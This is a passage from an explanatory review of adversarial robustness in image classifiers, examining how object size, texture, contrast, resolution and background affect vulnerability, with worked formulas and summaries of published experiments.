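Liang and colleagues also tested OTI on 200 medical images from Kvasir-SEG, a collection of photographs of polyps, which are growths in the digestive tract. The task was segmentation, in which a network decides whether each pixel belongs to a polyp. Here, people drew the masks by hand. Attacks with a budget of 4/255 did more damage to the segmentation of low-OTI images on six networks.

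The study measures the damage with three overlap scores, one of which is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (correctly marked polyp pixels) / (pixels marked by the network + true polyp pixels)

In the examples shown, four images with an OTI of about 0.045 have F1 scores between 0.96 and 0.98, while four with an OTI between 0.005 and 0.015 have scores between 0 and 0.36.

However, F1 depends on the size of the polyp. Suppose an attack's only effect is to make the network mark 1,000 extra pixels. For a polyp of 10,000 pixels, F1 falls from 1 to 20,000/21,000, or about 0.95. For one of 500 pixels, it falls to 1,000/2,000, or 0.5. Since low OTI often means a small polyp, part of the result could come from the scoring method. The samples are also small, with only 20 pictures in the lowest tenth.

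OTI can rank the images within a collection, but its scores are not comparable between collections, so it has no fixed threshold for vulnerability. A score of 0.045 is high among the polyp images, but Liang and colleagues give 0.082 as the score of a vulnerable ImageNet picture.

### Errors that were there before the attack

The success rate on ImageNet includes pictures that the target had already mislabelled. If a share e of the images is wrong beforehand, and the attack flips a share v of the rest, then

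success rate = e + (1 − e) × v

Suppose the error rate before the attack is 35% in the lowest-OTI tenth and 20% over all images. If the attack flips the labels of half the correctly classified images in both groups and never corrects a wrong label by accident, the success rates are 35 + 32.5 = 67.5% and 20 + 40 = 60%. Low-OTI images then seem 7.5 points more vulnerable, which is more than half of the 13.39-point gain, although the attack works equally well on both groups.

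Liang and colleagues do not report each OTI group's error rate before the attack, so the true size of this effect is unknown. They expect low-OTI images to be harder to classify, which is part of their explanation for why the score works.

Initial errors probably don't explain the whole gain, though. The success rates appear only in plots, and judging from their scales, the average over all images is between roughly 60% and 70%. If it was 65%, then 35% of all images were still classified correctly after the attack, compared with about 21.6% in the lowest tenth. If initial errors alone caused that drop, accuracy before the attack would have to fall by the same proportion, for example from 80% over all images to about 49% in the lowest tenth, which would be a very large drop. With the milder fall in the example above, from 80% to 65%, the attack would still have to flip 67% of the correctly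 classified low-OTI images, against 56% overall.

A targeted attack normally succeeds only if the target model returns the one class the attacker chose. An image that the model already misclassified would rarely meet that condition by accident. If Liang and colleagues counted success this way, initial errors cannot directly produce the 6.79-point gain in targeted attacks. That gain is probably their best evidence that low-OTI images really are easier to attack.

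The gain on adversarially trained targets is the most doubtful. Perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 tend to transfer poorly to these networks, so many of the apparent successes may be errors the networks would have made anyway. If the attack had no effect, a 12.24-point difference in error before the attack would account for the whole gain.

Other data confirm that images that resist attack also tend to be easy to classify. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, compared a set of resistant images with a set that was not resistant. Before any attack, the network VGG-16 mislabelled 10.2% of the resistant set and 31.3% of the other. If an attack's success rate included these initial errors, the two sets would differ by 21 points even if the attack did nothing. Under PGD with a budget of 0.01, about 2.5/255, VGG-16 still labelled 54.3%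 of the resistant set correctly, but none of the other set.

The same difficulty affects tests on commercial systems. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu with perturbations computed on their own networks. The attacks succeeded more often on pictures that these networks had mislabelled even before perturbation. Mao and colleagues suggest that such pictures lie closer to the decision boundary. But their success rate is a share of all pictures sent, so some of those pictures may have been too hard for the commercial services as well.

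Researchers can remove initial errors from the comparison in two ways. One is to attack only images that the target classifies correctly. This is simple, but it may make low-OTI images look harder to attack than they are, because the small or smooth objects that a network gets right are probably the clearest of their kind. The other way is to measure the minimum perturbation whether or not the model's original answer was right, as Raina and Gales do. This keeps every image and doesn't count existing errors as successful attacks.

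### Classes and confidence as hidden causes

Even a clean success rate would not establish whether object size and texture cause the vulnerability. An image's OTI and how easily attacks succeed on it may be correlated only because a third factor, called a confounder, influences both.

The object's class is an obvious possible confounder. Suppose a dataset is half snakes and half harps. Attacks succeed on 70% of the snakes, because there are many similar snake classes to confuse them with, and on 50% of the harps. Within each class, OTI makes no difference to the success rate. But snakes are thin and smooth, so they make up 80% of the tenth of images with the lowest OTI. The success rate in that tenth is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66%, compared with 60% over all images. This six-point difference comes entirely from the mix of classes.

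Comparing images within each class would remove this problem with little extra work. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images of each class, so one could select the five with the lowest OTI in every class and compare them with all 50. This again gives 5,000 images, but every class has the same weight in both groups. Any remaining gain would have to come from differences between images of the same class. The harp and sturgeon examples make this kind of comparison, but Liang and colleagues don't report it for the whole dataset.

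It is harder to separate the effect of OTI from that of the target's confidence. In the study's opening illustration, the target gave the correct class a probability of at least 98% on each of two resistant images, both before and after the attack. On the two vulnerable images, the probability fell from 96.8% and 78.5% to nearly zero. The vulnerable images have lower OTI, but the target was also less confident about them before the attack. Four images are weak evidence, but they are a reason to test whether OTI predicts anything that confidence does not.

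Comparing only images with equal confidence would answer that question, but it could mislead readers about causes. A small object may be easy to attack because its size makes the classifier less certain. In that case, holding confidence fixed hides part of the effect of size. But if bad focus independently lowers both texture and confidence, holding confidence fixed removes part of a false link between texture and vulnerability. The data alone cannot show which of these is happening, so a careful study would report results both with and without holding confidence fixed.

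### Statistical methods that would help

Comparing the lowest tenth with the average ignores the order of the other 90% of images. A rank correlation uses all of them. Each of n images gets a rank for OTI and another for its minimum perturbation, and d is the difference between an image's two ranks. If there are no ties, Spearman's formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

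Suppose five images have OTI ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and perturbation ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A result near 0 would mean that OTI is of little use for ordering images, even if the images with the lowest tenth of OTI values stood out. Averaging correlations calculated within each class would also account for the mix of classes.

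Regression can separate several factors at once. For images that the target classifies correctly, a suitable model would be

log-odds of being fooled = class term + β₁ × log(object area ratio) + β₂ × log(average object texture) + β₃ × confidence

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being fooled to the chance of not being fooled. The class term lets each class have its own baseline, and each β shows how the log-odds changes with one factor while the others stay fixed. Because OTI is area times texture, its logarithm is log(area) + log(texture). Ranking by OTI therefore assumes that β₁ and β₂ are equal, which the regression could check. If β₂ were near zero, OTI would predict fooling only through object size. The analysis would also have to group repeated attacks on the same picture, since eight results from one photograph are not independent.

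Mao and colleagues did such an analysis, but for attack settings rather than image content. They added factors to a regression in stages and recorded how much of the variation in the services' error rates it explained. On the ImageNet pictures, the choice of service alone explained 64.5%. Adding how they trained the surrogate raised this only to 65.6%, and adding the choice of attack raised it to 89.9%.

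The same method could show how much size and texture explain beyond class and confidence, but the result would be harder to interpret. Mao and colleagues tested all 648 combinations of the factors in this regression, so the factors were uncorrelated. In photographs, size, texture and confidence tend to vary together, and the regression would attribute the variation they jointly explain to whichever factor is entered first.

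### Related work on image properties

Few other studies have linked the vulnerability of individual images to measured visible properties. Pestana and colleagues come closest. They downloaded about a million pictures from Flickr and kept the 434,337 that three networks all labelled correctly, which excluded images that any of those networks misclassified from the start. From these they built a collection of more than 15,000 resistant images. They also describe a set of texture measures based on how often each pair of grey levels occurs side by side. One of them, which they call contrast, averages the squared difference between neighbouring pixels, so it is closer to texture intensity than to global or foreground-background contrast.

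*Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes* (2019) also connects attacks with describable features of objects. It compares the attributes that a network predicts for an image before and after an attack, and finds that they shift towards those of the wrong class. This helps to explain an error after it has happened, but does not show which images an attack was likely to work on.

A study of human vision is a better model for the missing research. *How hard can it be?* (2017) gave each image in PASCAL VOC 2012 a difficulty score based on how people performed when searching it for an object. It then correlated these scores with various image properties and trained models to predict the difficulty of new images. Replacing the human score with each image's minimum perturbation, averaged over several networks, would directly test size, texture and contrast together.

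## Experiments that change contrast and resolution

In controlled experiments, researchers have changed only the global contrast or only the resolution of a set of images and attacked them again. In most of these experiments, networks were easier to fool at lower contrast and at higher resolution. A ranking, by comparison, uses different photographs, which may also differ in class, focus and much else.

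### Half, normal and double contrast

Pan and Zufelt made three versions of each of five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. One version kept the original global contrast, one halved it and one doubled it. They trained a separate network on each version, so no network had to classify images at a contrast missing from its training data.

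They attacked each network with full access, using FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. The perturbation budgets were 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. They measured accuracy on the attacked images without a defence, after JPEG compression, and after total variation minimisation (TVM), which smooths out small fluctuations in brightness.

Before the attacks, contrast made little difference to accuracy. The MNIST networks labelled 97.97% of images correctly at half contrast, 98.34% at normal contrast and 98.44% at double contrast. On ImageNet, accuracy was 69.5%, 70.1% and 68.0% respectively. Errors made before the attack therefore can't explain a large gap between contrast levels after it.

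On undefended MNIST networks at 2/255, accuracy at half contrast was about 7 to 8 percentage points lower than for the other versions. Under FGSM at 16/255, the gap was 33 points. Accuracy at normal contrast was only about 2 to 4 points lower than at double contrast, and chance differences between two training runs might explain some of that. Results on Fashion-MNIST were very similar, and higher contrast mostly helped on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 too.

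In some tests, though, double contrast gave lower accuracy than normal contrast. On MNIST this happened in several tests at 2/255, for example when a defence was used against FGSM. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it happened in several tests at 16/255, including PGD against JPEG compression on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet with TVM, accuracy rose with contrast for every attack and budget. With JPEG compression, normal contrast gave the lowest accuracy under BIM and PGD, so both halving and doubling the contrast helped.

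The results for undefended ImageNet networks don't show whether contrast affects robustness, because every attack pushed accuracy below 5% at every contrast setting. Pan and Zufelt drew no conclusions from the small differences that remained. Even their smallest perturbation budget, 2/255, was too large for networks this fragile. Using budgets well below 1/255, or measuring the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image, could have revealed a difference.

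The defended DeepFool results are not much use either, because accuracy barely changed with the perturbation budget. DeepFool stops soon after the label changes, so it leaves most of a large budget unused, and compression easily removes the small perturbation it makes.

### Why a fixed budget penalises low contrast

Pan and Zufelt suggest that higher contrast makes edges and other useful features easier for a network to recognise. There is a simpler possible reason, which is a derivation added here and not a claim of theirs. Suppose an experimenter scales contrast by a factor c around mid-grey, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

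new value = 0.5 + c × (old value − 0.5)

Suppose also that the retrained network undoes the scaling and then classifies the result exactly as the original network would. To undo it, the network computes

old value = 0.5 + (new value − 0.5) / c

If an attacker adds δ to a pixel value after contrast is scaled by c, undoing the scaling turns that change into δ/c. A budget of ε on the scaled image therefore acts like ε/c on the original. For example, a budget of 4/255 acts like 8/255 at half contrast and 2/255 at double contrast.

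If two neighbouring pixels have brightness levels of 100 and 140, an attacker has to move each by 20 levels to erase the difference. At half contrast they are only 20 levels apart, so moving each by 10 is enough. Halving the contrast shrinks the differences that make up the picture, but the attacker's budget remains the same number of levels.

The rule fails when contrast is doubled because some pixel values are clipped. Values of 0.10 and 0.20 would become −0.30 and −0.10, but no pixel can be darker than 0, so both turn black. A network cannot recover the difference between them, so the assumption that it undoes the scaling fails for shadows and highlights.

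Halving the contrast causes no clipping, but it gives the attacker more room to change pixels. An attacker can't darken a pixel that is already black. After halving, that pixel has a value of 0.25 and can go down as well as up, so low contrast could make a classifier even easier to fool than the rule predicts. The extra room probably matters little. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) let an attack push pixels beyond the range from 0 to 1 and did not find the change in results they would have expected if the limit mattered. Their networks were adversarially trained, though, unlike those of Pan and Zufelt.

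Rounding to whole brightness levels also loses information. Levels 100 and 101 become 113.75 and 114.25 at half contrast, and both round to 114. The recovered value can be off by as much as one level, which matters more at a budget of 2/255 than at 16/255.

### How well the rule fits the results

The rule predicts that accuracy before an attack stays the same, and it nearly did. It also predicts that a half-contrast network at 2/255 is as accurate as a normal one at 4/255, and so on up the scale. The gap between the two networks at the same budget should grow with the budget until both approach zero accuracy, and then shrink. The MNIST gap did grow, from 7 or 8 points to 33, and the undefended ImageNet networks were all near zero, but these results agree with the rule only in direction. Since each budget is twice the one before, the rule could be checked exactly by comparing each half-contrast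 accuracy with the normal accuracy one budget higher.

On MNIST, the rule also explains why doubling the contrast helped less than halving it hurt. At a budget of 2/255, doubling the contrast acts like cutting the budget by 1/255, whereas halving it acts like raising the budget by 2/255. Clipping further reduces the benefit of doubling because most MNIST pixels are already black or white and can't be moved further apart.

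The cases where double contrast did worse than normal contradict the rule. Clipping may explain some of them because it removes detail, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 before the attack was lower at double contrast (72.2%) than at normal contrast (74.6%). A retrained network also differs from the original network with a correction in front. The rule doesn't cover the defences, because JPEG compression and TVM treat strong and weak detail differently.

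Halving the contrast also halves texture intensity, so the experiment supports the claim that smooth images make classifiers easier to fool just as well as the claim that low-contrast images do.

### One faint image among many

Each network in this experiment received images at only one level of contrast. This differs from asking which images in a collection are vulnerable, where a single network has to classify both foggy and clear photographs.

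For a linear classifier, the effect on one image can be worked out exactly. Let s be its score for the original image and g its score for a blank mid-grey picture. When the contrast changes by a factor c, the new score is

new score = c × s + (1 − c) × g

The weights stay the same, so the minimum perturbation changes in proportion to the size of the score. In the earlier example, a 100-pixel picture with a score of 0.4 needed a change of 0.008 per pixel. If the blank picture scores 0, halving the contrast cuts the score to 0.2 and the minimum perturbation to 0.004. The penalty is the same as before, but here it arises because the leading class has a smaller lead.

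The effect of lowering contrast depends on the blank picture's score. If that score is 0.4, the faint image also scores 0.4, and the classifier is no easier to fool. If it is −0.6, the faint image scores −0.1, and the classifier gets it wrong before any attack. Low contrast should therefore make some classes more vulnerable than others, depending on which label the classifier tends to give nearly blank images. Real networks are not linear, so this prediction needs to be tested by training one network once and attacking the same photographs at several contrast levels.

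### Moving pixels towards black, white or grey

Ding and colleagues changed pixel values before Pan and Zufelt did, and they used adversarially trained networks. They took each pixel's distance from mid-grey, as a fraction of the largest possible distance, and raised it to the power 2/p. At p = 2 nothing changes. A pixel of 0.7, which is 40% of the way from mid-grey to white, moves to 16% of the way (0.58) at p = 1 and to about 89% (0.95) at p = 16.

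They trained and tested a new network on each version of CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

| Version of CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Pixels closer to grey (p = 1) | 33.0% |
| Original (p = 2) | 43.2% |
| Pixels closer to black or white (p = 16) | 79.7% |

Accuracy on unattacked images fell from 85.4% for the original version to 80.0% at p = 16, so the gain in robustness did not come from an easier classification task. Adversarial training evidently doesn't remove the advantage of high contrast.

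Ding and colleagues also made brighter and darker versions of CIFAR-10, imitating different photographic exposures. Accuracy under attack again varied widely across the versions, although ordinarily trained networks classified the unattacked images about equally well in each. Measured robustness therefore depends partly on how the pictures were taken and processed.

Another of their experiments shows that lowering contrast sometimes doesn't make a network easier to fool. They took a version of MNIST with only black and white pixels and scaled it around mid-grey by 0.79, as in the derivation above. They attacked with a budget of 0.3, which should act like 0.38 on the unscaled images, yet the network withstood the attack on 98.5% of them. The scaling turns black into 0.105 and white into 0.895. An attacker can bring these no closer than 0.405 and 0.595, so a network can still tell them apart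 by checking which side of mid-grey they are on. That method fails once the budget exceeds half the distance between the two shades, so low contrast can do no harm up to some budget and severe harm beyond it.

The same test included a version of MNIST with blurred grey rims around the strokes. The average distance between images of different classes was the same as in the scaled black-and-white version, but the network withstood attack on only 89.6% of images, so total contrast does not explain the difference. The soft edges gave the attacker intermediate greys that could be made either lighter or darker. This is some evidence, though only from handwritten digits, that smoothness has an effect of its own.

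### Perturbations that change what a person sees

The same budget also looks different to a person depending on the image's contrast. If an attack makes a faint picture of a frog look like a deer to a person, a classifier that answers "deer" has not made a mistake. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, propose that smaller budgets are enough to change the apparent class of low-contrast images. In their examples from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, high-contrast images kept their apparent class at large budgets, while low-contrast images did not. They treat a budget of 8/255 as invisible on CIFAR-10 but only 4/255 on SVHN, because many SVHN images have low contrast.

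This could make faint images look more vulnerable than they are. On CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues found that perturbations of 32/255 often change the class a person would give, and by the rule above, a perturbation of 16/255 at half contrast acts like one of 32/255. The problem mainly affects adversarially trained networks, because attacks on them tend to add features of another class to the picture. Attacks on ordinary networks, such as the ones Pan and Zufelt used, tend to look like noise and leave the object recognisable.

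Addepalli and colleagues also scored individual test images for contrast, using the variance in intensity among the 20% of pixels that deviated most from the average. They sorted the images into ten groups by this score, which could have helped show whether low-contrast images are easier to fool. However, they plotted only how far their own defence outperformed another in each group. That advantage grew with contrast, but how vulnerable each group was can't be inferred from it.

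### Small and large versions of the same images

In a second set of experiments, Pan and Zufelt varied the image resolution and kept the same attacks, budgets and defences. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at 14, 28 and 56 pixels a side, CIFAR at 16, 32 and 64, and ImageNet at 56, 112 and 224.

Without a defence, the smallest MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images were the hardest to attack, with one exception. On CIFAR-100, the original 32-pixel images did best for every attack and budget. The 16-pixel versions may have lost too much detail for a network to separate 100 similar classes, so the attacks may not have caused all of their errors. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret because networks trained from scratch on the resized images never got above 65% accuracy, and Pan and Zufelt had to start from the weights of the 32-pixel network instead. On ImageNet, the accuracy of undefended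 networks under attack was between 0 and 3.1% at every size.

The defences often reversed the order. At small budgets, larger images generally did better, because compression and smoothing destroy more of the important information in a small image. On 14-pixel MNIST images, TVM lowered accuracy more than the attack did at budgets up to 8/255. At large budgets, accuracy usually fell faster on the larger images. ImageNet pictures at 224 pixels did very poorly with JPEG compression at 8/255 and 16/255, but with TVM they still had the highest accuracy at every budget.

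### Why more pixels can help an attacker

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, explain why resolution might matter. Their argument starts with a single artificial neuron that adds up d input values, each multiplied by a weight. Before training, programmers usually set the weights at random with a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps the output at a steady scale however many inputs there are. An attacker who changes every input by ε in the most harmful direction moves the output by about

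d × (1/√d) × ε = √d × ε

A colour image measuring 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the square root of that number is about 55. At 256 by 256 pixels, the image has 196,608 values, and the square root is about 443, so the same change per pixel moves the output eight times as far as in the smaller image.

This corrects Goodfellow and colleagues' simpler linear argument. In the earlier example, increasing the image from 100 to 10,000 pixels with the same weights and score made the minimum perturbation 100 times smaller. If the weights shrink as they do in a real network, the minimum perturbation becomes only ten times smaller.

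Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the square-root rule holds for a wide range of networks before training. The proof assumes that the weights are random and independent, and that each unit passes on its signal about half the time. It doesn't cover residual connections, the shortcuts between layers used in ResNets. Average pooling, which replaces a block of neighbouring values with their mean, is an exception to the rule because its weights are smaller. A network that reduced its image only by average pooling should in theory be no more vulnerable at high resolution than at low resolution. Trained networks with average pooling were harder to fool than others, but by less than the theory predicts.

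To test whether the rule holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying each pixel into a block. They trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size and attacked them with perturbations of at most about 0.2/255. The gradients still grew with the square root of the number of input values, and vulnerability grew with them, while accuracy on unattacked images stayed the same.

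The copied pixels contain no new information, so a network could average each block and proceed as if the image were small. An attacker limited to ε per pixel would then gain nothing from the enlargement. Networks don't learn to do this through ordinary training, but adversarial training brings them close to it. When adversarial training was strong enough, the effect of resolution disappeared, although accuracy on unattacked images began to fall at about the same training strength.

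Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the test on about 80,000 ImageNet pictures in 12 broad classes, this time shrinking them from 256 pixels, so the larger images contained real detail. Vulnerability again rose with resolution. But adversarially trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full-size pictures than on the shrunken ones, so shrinking images is not a good defence in itself.

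### The same photographs at 64 to 400 pixels

The largest study of resolution, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, June 2026), shrank three sets of high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 computer-generated pictures, and the classifier has to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

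The experiments used four network designs: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a classifier built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Each design came in four forms: undefended, with JPEG compression, with a denoising step and with adversarial training. There were 192 networks, one for each combination of dataset, design, form and resolution. The attack searched for the smallest change that altered the label, and the experiments counted only images the network had classified correctly before the attack.

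Their measure is the mean squared change per pixel value at which 90% of the attacks succeed. Taking its square root and multiplying by 255 gives a typical change, measured in brightness levels. The table shows this figure for the most robust network at each resolution.

| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
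| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The change needed to fool the classifiers fell at every step, and the same trend held for nearly every individual network. Some of the drop for VegSeed reflects a change of architecture, because the most robust network was EfficientNet at 64 pixels and ResNet-50 at the other sizes. For adversarially trained ResNet-50 alone, the needed change fell from about 4.0 levels to 1.7.

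The square-root rule predicts a steeper fall than most of these results show. Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side multiplies the number of values by 39, so the change per pixel needed to fool a network should become about six times smaller. On Food-30, it became 2.4 times smaller for the most robust networks, 2.8 times for the undefended ResNet-50 and 5.3 times for the undefended MobileNet. On ResynthDB, it became about 11 times smaller for the undefended ResNet-50, a steeper fall than the rule predicts. The rule describes untrained random networks, so close agreement would have been surprising.

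The conclusion that larger images are easier to attack also depends on the norm. For the most robust Food-30 networks, the L2 length of the perturbation needed for a 90% attack success rate rises from about 2.0 at 64 pixels to 5.2 at 400. With a fixed L2 budget of 3.0, the larger images would look harder to fool. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that an L2 budget should grow with the square root of the number of values in the image, because the image's L2 length grows at that rate. That scaling keeps the perturbation equally strong relative to the image and makes the change per pixel the fairer comparison.

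The CLIP results suggest that the number of inputs is not the whole explanation. CLIP resizes every picture to 224 pixels a side, so the network always received the same number of values. But the mean squared change needed to fool it on Food-30 fell to less than a sixth of its value as picture size rose from 64 to 400 pixels. The fine detail in larger pictures may give the network more features that an attacker can exploit. An attacker who works on the picture before resizing can also choose which pixels to alter.

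Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves a result that applies to every possible classifier of images n pixels a side. For every class but one, an L2 perturbation of order √n is enough to change the label of all but a tiny fraction of the images in that class. Spread over n² pixels, this is a typical change of order 1/√n per pixel, which shrinks as the image grows. But the theorem counts every possible grid of pixels, and nearly all of those look like static rather than photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that the share of possible grids belonging to each class shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises, so a theorem about typical grids need not hold for photographs.

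### Resolution is not object size

Resizing a picture leaves the object area ratio unchanged, so none of these experiments tests the effect of object size. Mistaking image size for object size would reverse the conclusion, because smaller images tended to be harder to attack, whereas Liang and colleagues found that images with smaller objects were easier to attack.

Enlarging a picture does give the attacker more values to control. It also lowers texture intensity, because the same change in brightness is spread over more pixels. For example, where each pixel is 0.02 brighter than the last, the Sobel response is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. Doubling each pixel in width and height reduces the response to 0.08. Because enlarged images are smoother by this measure, an experiment on resolution can't fully separate the effect of more pixels from the effect of less texture.

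At higher resolution, each of a network's filters also covers less of the object. A filter three pixels wide might cover a dog's whole eye in a small picture but only part of the pupil in a large one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues spaced out the inputs to their filters so that each filter covered a similar part of the scene at every image size. Pan and Zufelt adapted only the pooling near the end of their networks, so their results combine the effect of extra pixels with the effect of filters covering less of the scene.

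Resolution helps little in predicting which images within a benchmark are vulnerable, because a network usually receives all of them at the same size. But the original files may differ in resolution, and this can affect how textured the resized images are. A thumbnail enlarged to 224 pixels has less fine detail than a large photograph shrunk to that size, so a ranking by texture would place the thumbnail lower even if both showed the same dog at the same size in the frame.

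## Experiments that separate the object from its background

Cropping a photograph to the object changes how much of the picture the object fills, which resizing does not, so crops come close to a test of object size. Other experiments keep the whole picture but let an attacker alter only the object or only the background. Others replace the background and keep the object. These experiments show where in a picture a classifier is sensitive.

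### Cropping real-world photographs

In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) compared attacks on full photographs with attacks on crops of the labelled object. The photographs came from ObjectNet, for which paid volunteers photographed household objects at home from many angles and against many backgrounds. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in 18,574 photographs and chose 1,130 of these for the attacks, ten from each of 113 classes that also exist in ImageNet. Borji tested three ImageNet networks on each one, whole and cropped to the box, with both versions resized to 224 × 224 pixels. The table shows the share of images the networks still labelled correctly under a full-access FGSM attack.

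| Network | Full image, 2/255 | Box, 2/255 | Full image, 8/255 | Box, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.53% | 3.27% | 0.09% | 1.06% |
| Inception-v3 | 3.18% | 9.03% | 1.42% | 4.87% |
| ResNet-152 | 2.39% | 10.62% | 1.15% | 6.64% |

Every network did better on the crops than on the full photographs, but accuracy was very low on both. At 8/255, VGG-19 correctly classified 1 of the 1,130 full photographs and 12 crops. A stronger attack than FGSM would probably have left even fewer images correctly classified.

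Some of the gain comes from correcting errors that the attack didn't cause, because cropping also raised accuracy on unattacked photographs by 20 to 30 percentage points. If the attack fooled the network on the same fraction of correctly labelled pictures with and without cropping, accuracy under attack would grow by the same factor as accuracy before it. For ResNet-152 at 2/255, accuracy under attack grew 4.4-fold. A 25-point gain before the attack would match that factor only if accuracy rose from about 7% to 32%. Since 7% seems too low for this network, cropping probably made the correctly labelled pictures harder to attack. For Inception-v3, the required rise is from 14% to 39%, which is more plausible.

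### Less background, a larger object or a more familiar picture

Borji's explanation is that a full photograph contains more pixels that hardly matter to the network's decision, which gives the attacker more opportunity. The linear formula for the minimum perturbation, |s| / ‖w‖₁, shows how such pixels could help an attacker. Background pixels may add almost nothing to the score s because their contributions cancel out, but their weights still add to ‖w‖₁, so the attacker can use all of them.

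Cropping also enlarges the object. If it makes the object f times as wide in the network's input, the object area ratio grows by a factor of f². The average Sobel response inside the object falls by a factor of about f, as it does in any enlarged picture, so OTI, the product of the two, rises by a factor of about f. Borji's result therefore agrees with the ranking of Liang and colleagues, but it conflicts with the idea that smoothness alone makes a classifier easier to fool.

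In an input of fixed size, a larger object always means less background, so cropping can't separate the effect of object size from that of the amount of background. An experiment could separate them by attacking only the object's pixels in both the cropped and uncropped images. If the classifier were still harder to fool on the crops, the amount of background open to attack couldn't be the reason.

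A third possibility is that the crops look more like the training images, since ImageNet photographs often show a single object close up. Borji tested this with 1,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset with hand-drawn masks for many objects. He trained one ResNet-18 on full images, one on bounding-box crops and one on segmented objects against a dark background, then attacked each with FGSM and five-step PGD on the kind of image it had trained on. Robustness still improved from full images to boxes to segmented objects. A mismatch with the training images is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although all three networks started from ImageNet weights and trained on only 700 images.

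Accuracy before the attack again varied, from 66.9% for full images to 78% for boxes and 80.3% for segmented objects. The last two figures are close enough that initial errors explain little of the difference between boxes and segmented objects under attack. But a dark background also changes the object's contrast with its surroundings, so comparing boxes with segmented objects doesn't isolate the effect of removing the background either.

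### Attacks confined to one region

When Borji discarded the part of each perturbation that fell on the background, the networks resisted even better. For a linear classifier, restricting the attack to one region can't make it easier, because the minimum perturbation is |s| divided by the sum of the absolute weights in that region, and this sum can't exceed the sum for the whole image. It is more useful to ask how much protection the restriction gives.

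*Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports much better resistance to FGSM on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST after removing background perturbations. *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also reports a gain in robustness from training on object pixels only. Both papers describe their results as upper bounds because they assume the defender can find the object reliably even during an attack.

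An attacker can also greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy without changing the object. Rothberg et al. (2019), in *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, perturbed only background pixels and cut accuracy from 99.19% to 0.08% on MNIST and from 95.17% to 59.26% on CIFAR-10. The empty space around a stroke helps to identify a digit, which makes the MNIST result less surprising. Filling the gaps in a 3, for example, turns it into an 8. On ImageNet, the attack in *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (2020) changed only pixels outside the object's bounding box and still succeeded on 90% to 95% of images, but it needed more queries to the classifier than an attack on the whole image.

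These tests compare object and background unfairly, because one region usually has more pixels than the other. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, avoided this by letting the attacker change the same number of pixels in each region. Their attack tries many positions and colours, keeps the combinations that most reduce the network's confidence in the correct class, and repeats. The table gives its success rate when it changes one pixel.

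| Network | Dataset | Anywhere | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | CIFAR-10 | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| NiN | CIFAR-10 | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 11.2% | 10.7% | 6.9% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

Restricting the attack to the object barely lowered the success rate, while restricting it to the background cut the rate by 38% to 73%. Initial errors can't have inflated these figures, because AlexNet mislabels about 43% of unattacked images, far more than the 11.2% that count as successes. The ImageNet samples are small, though. The attacks used 420 images per network, and for ResNet-50 the object attack succeeded on 13 and the background attack on four.

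A one-pixel attack looks for the most sensitive pixel in a region and may change it completely. An L-infinity attack changes every pixel slightly, and the effects add up. The object can easily contain the most sensitive pixel while a larger background has the greater total effect.

### Attacking the bird or its surroundings

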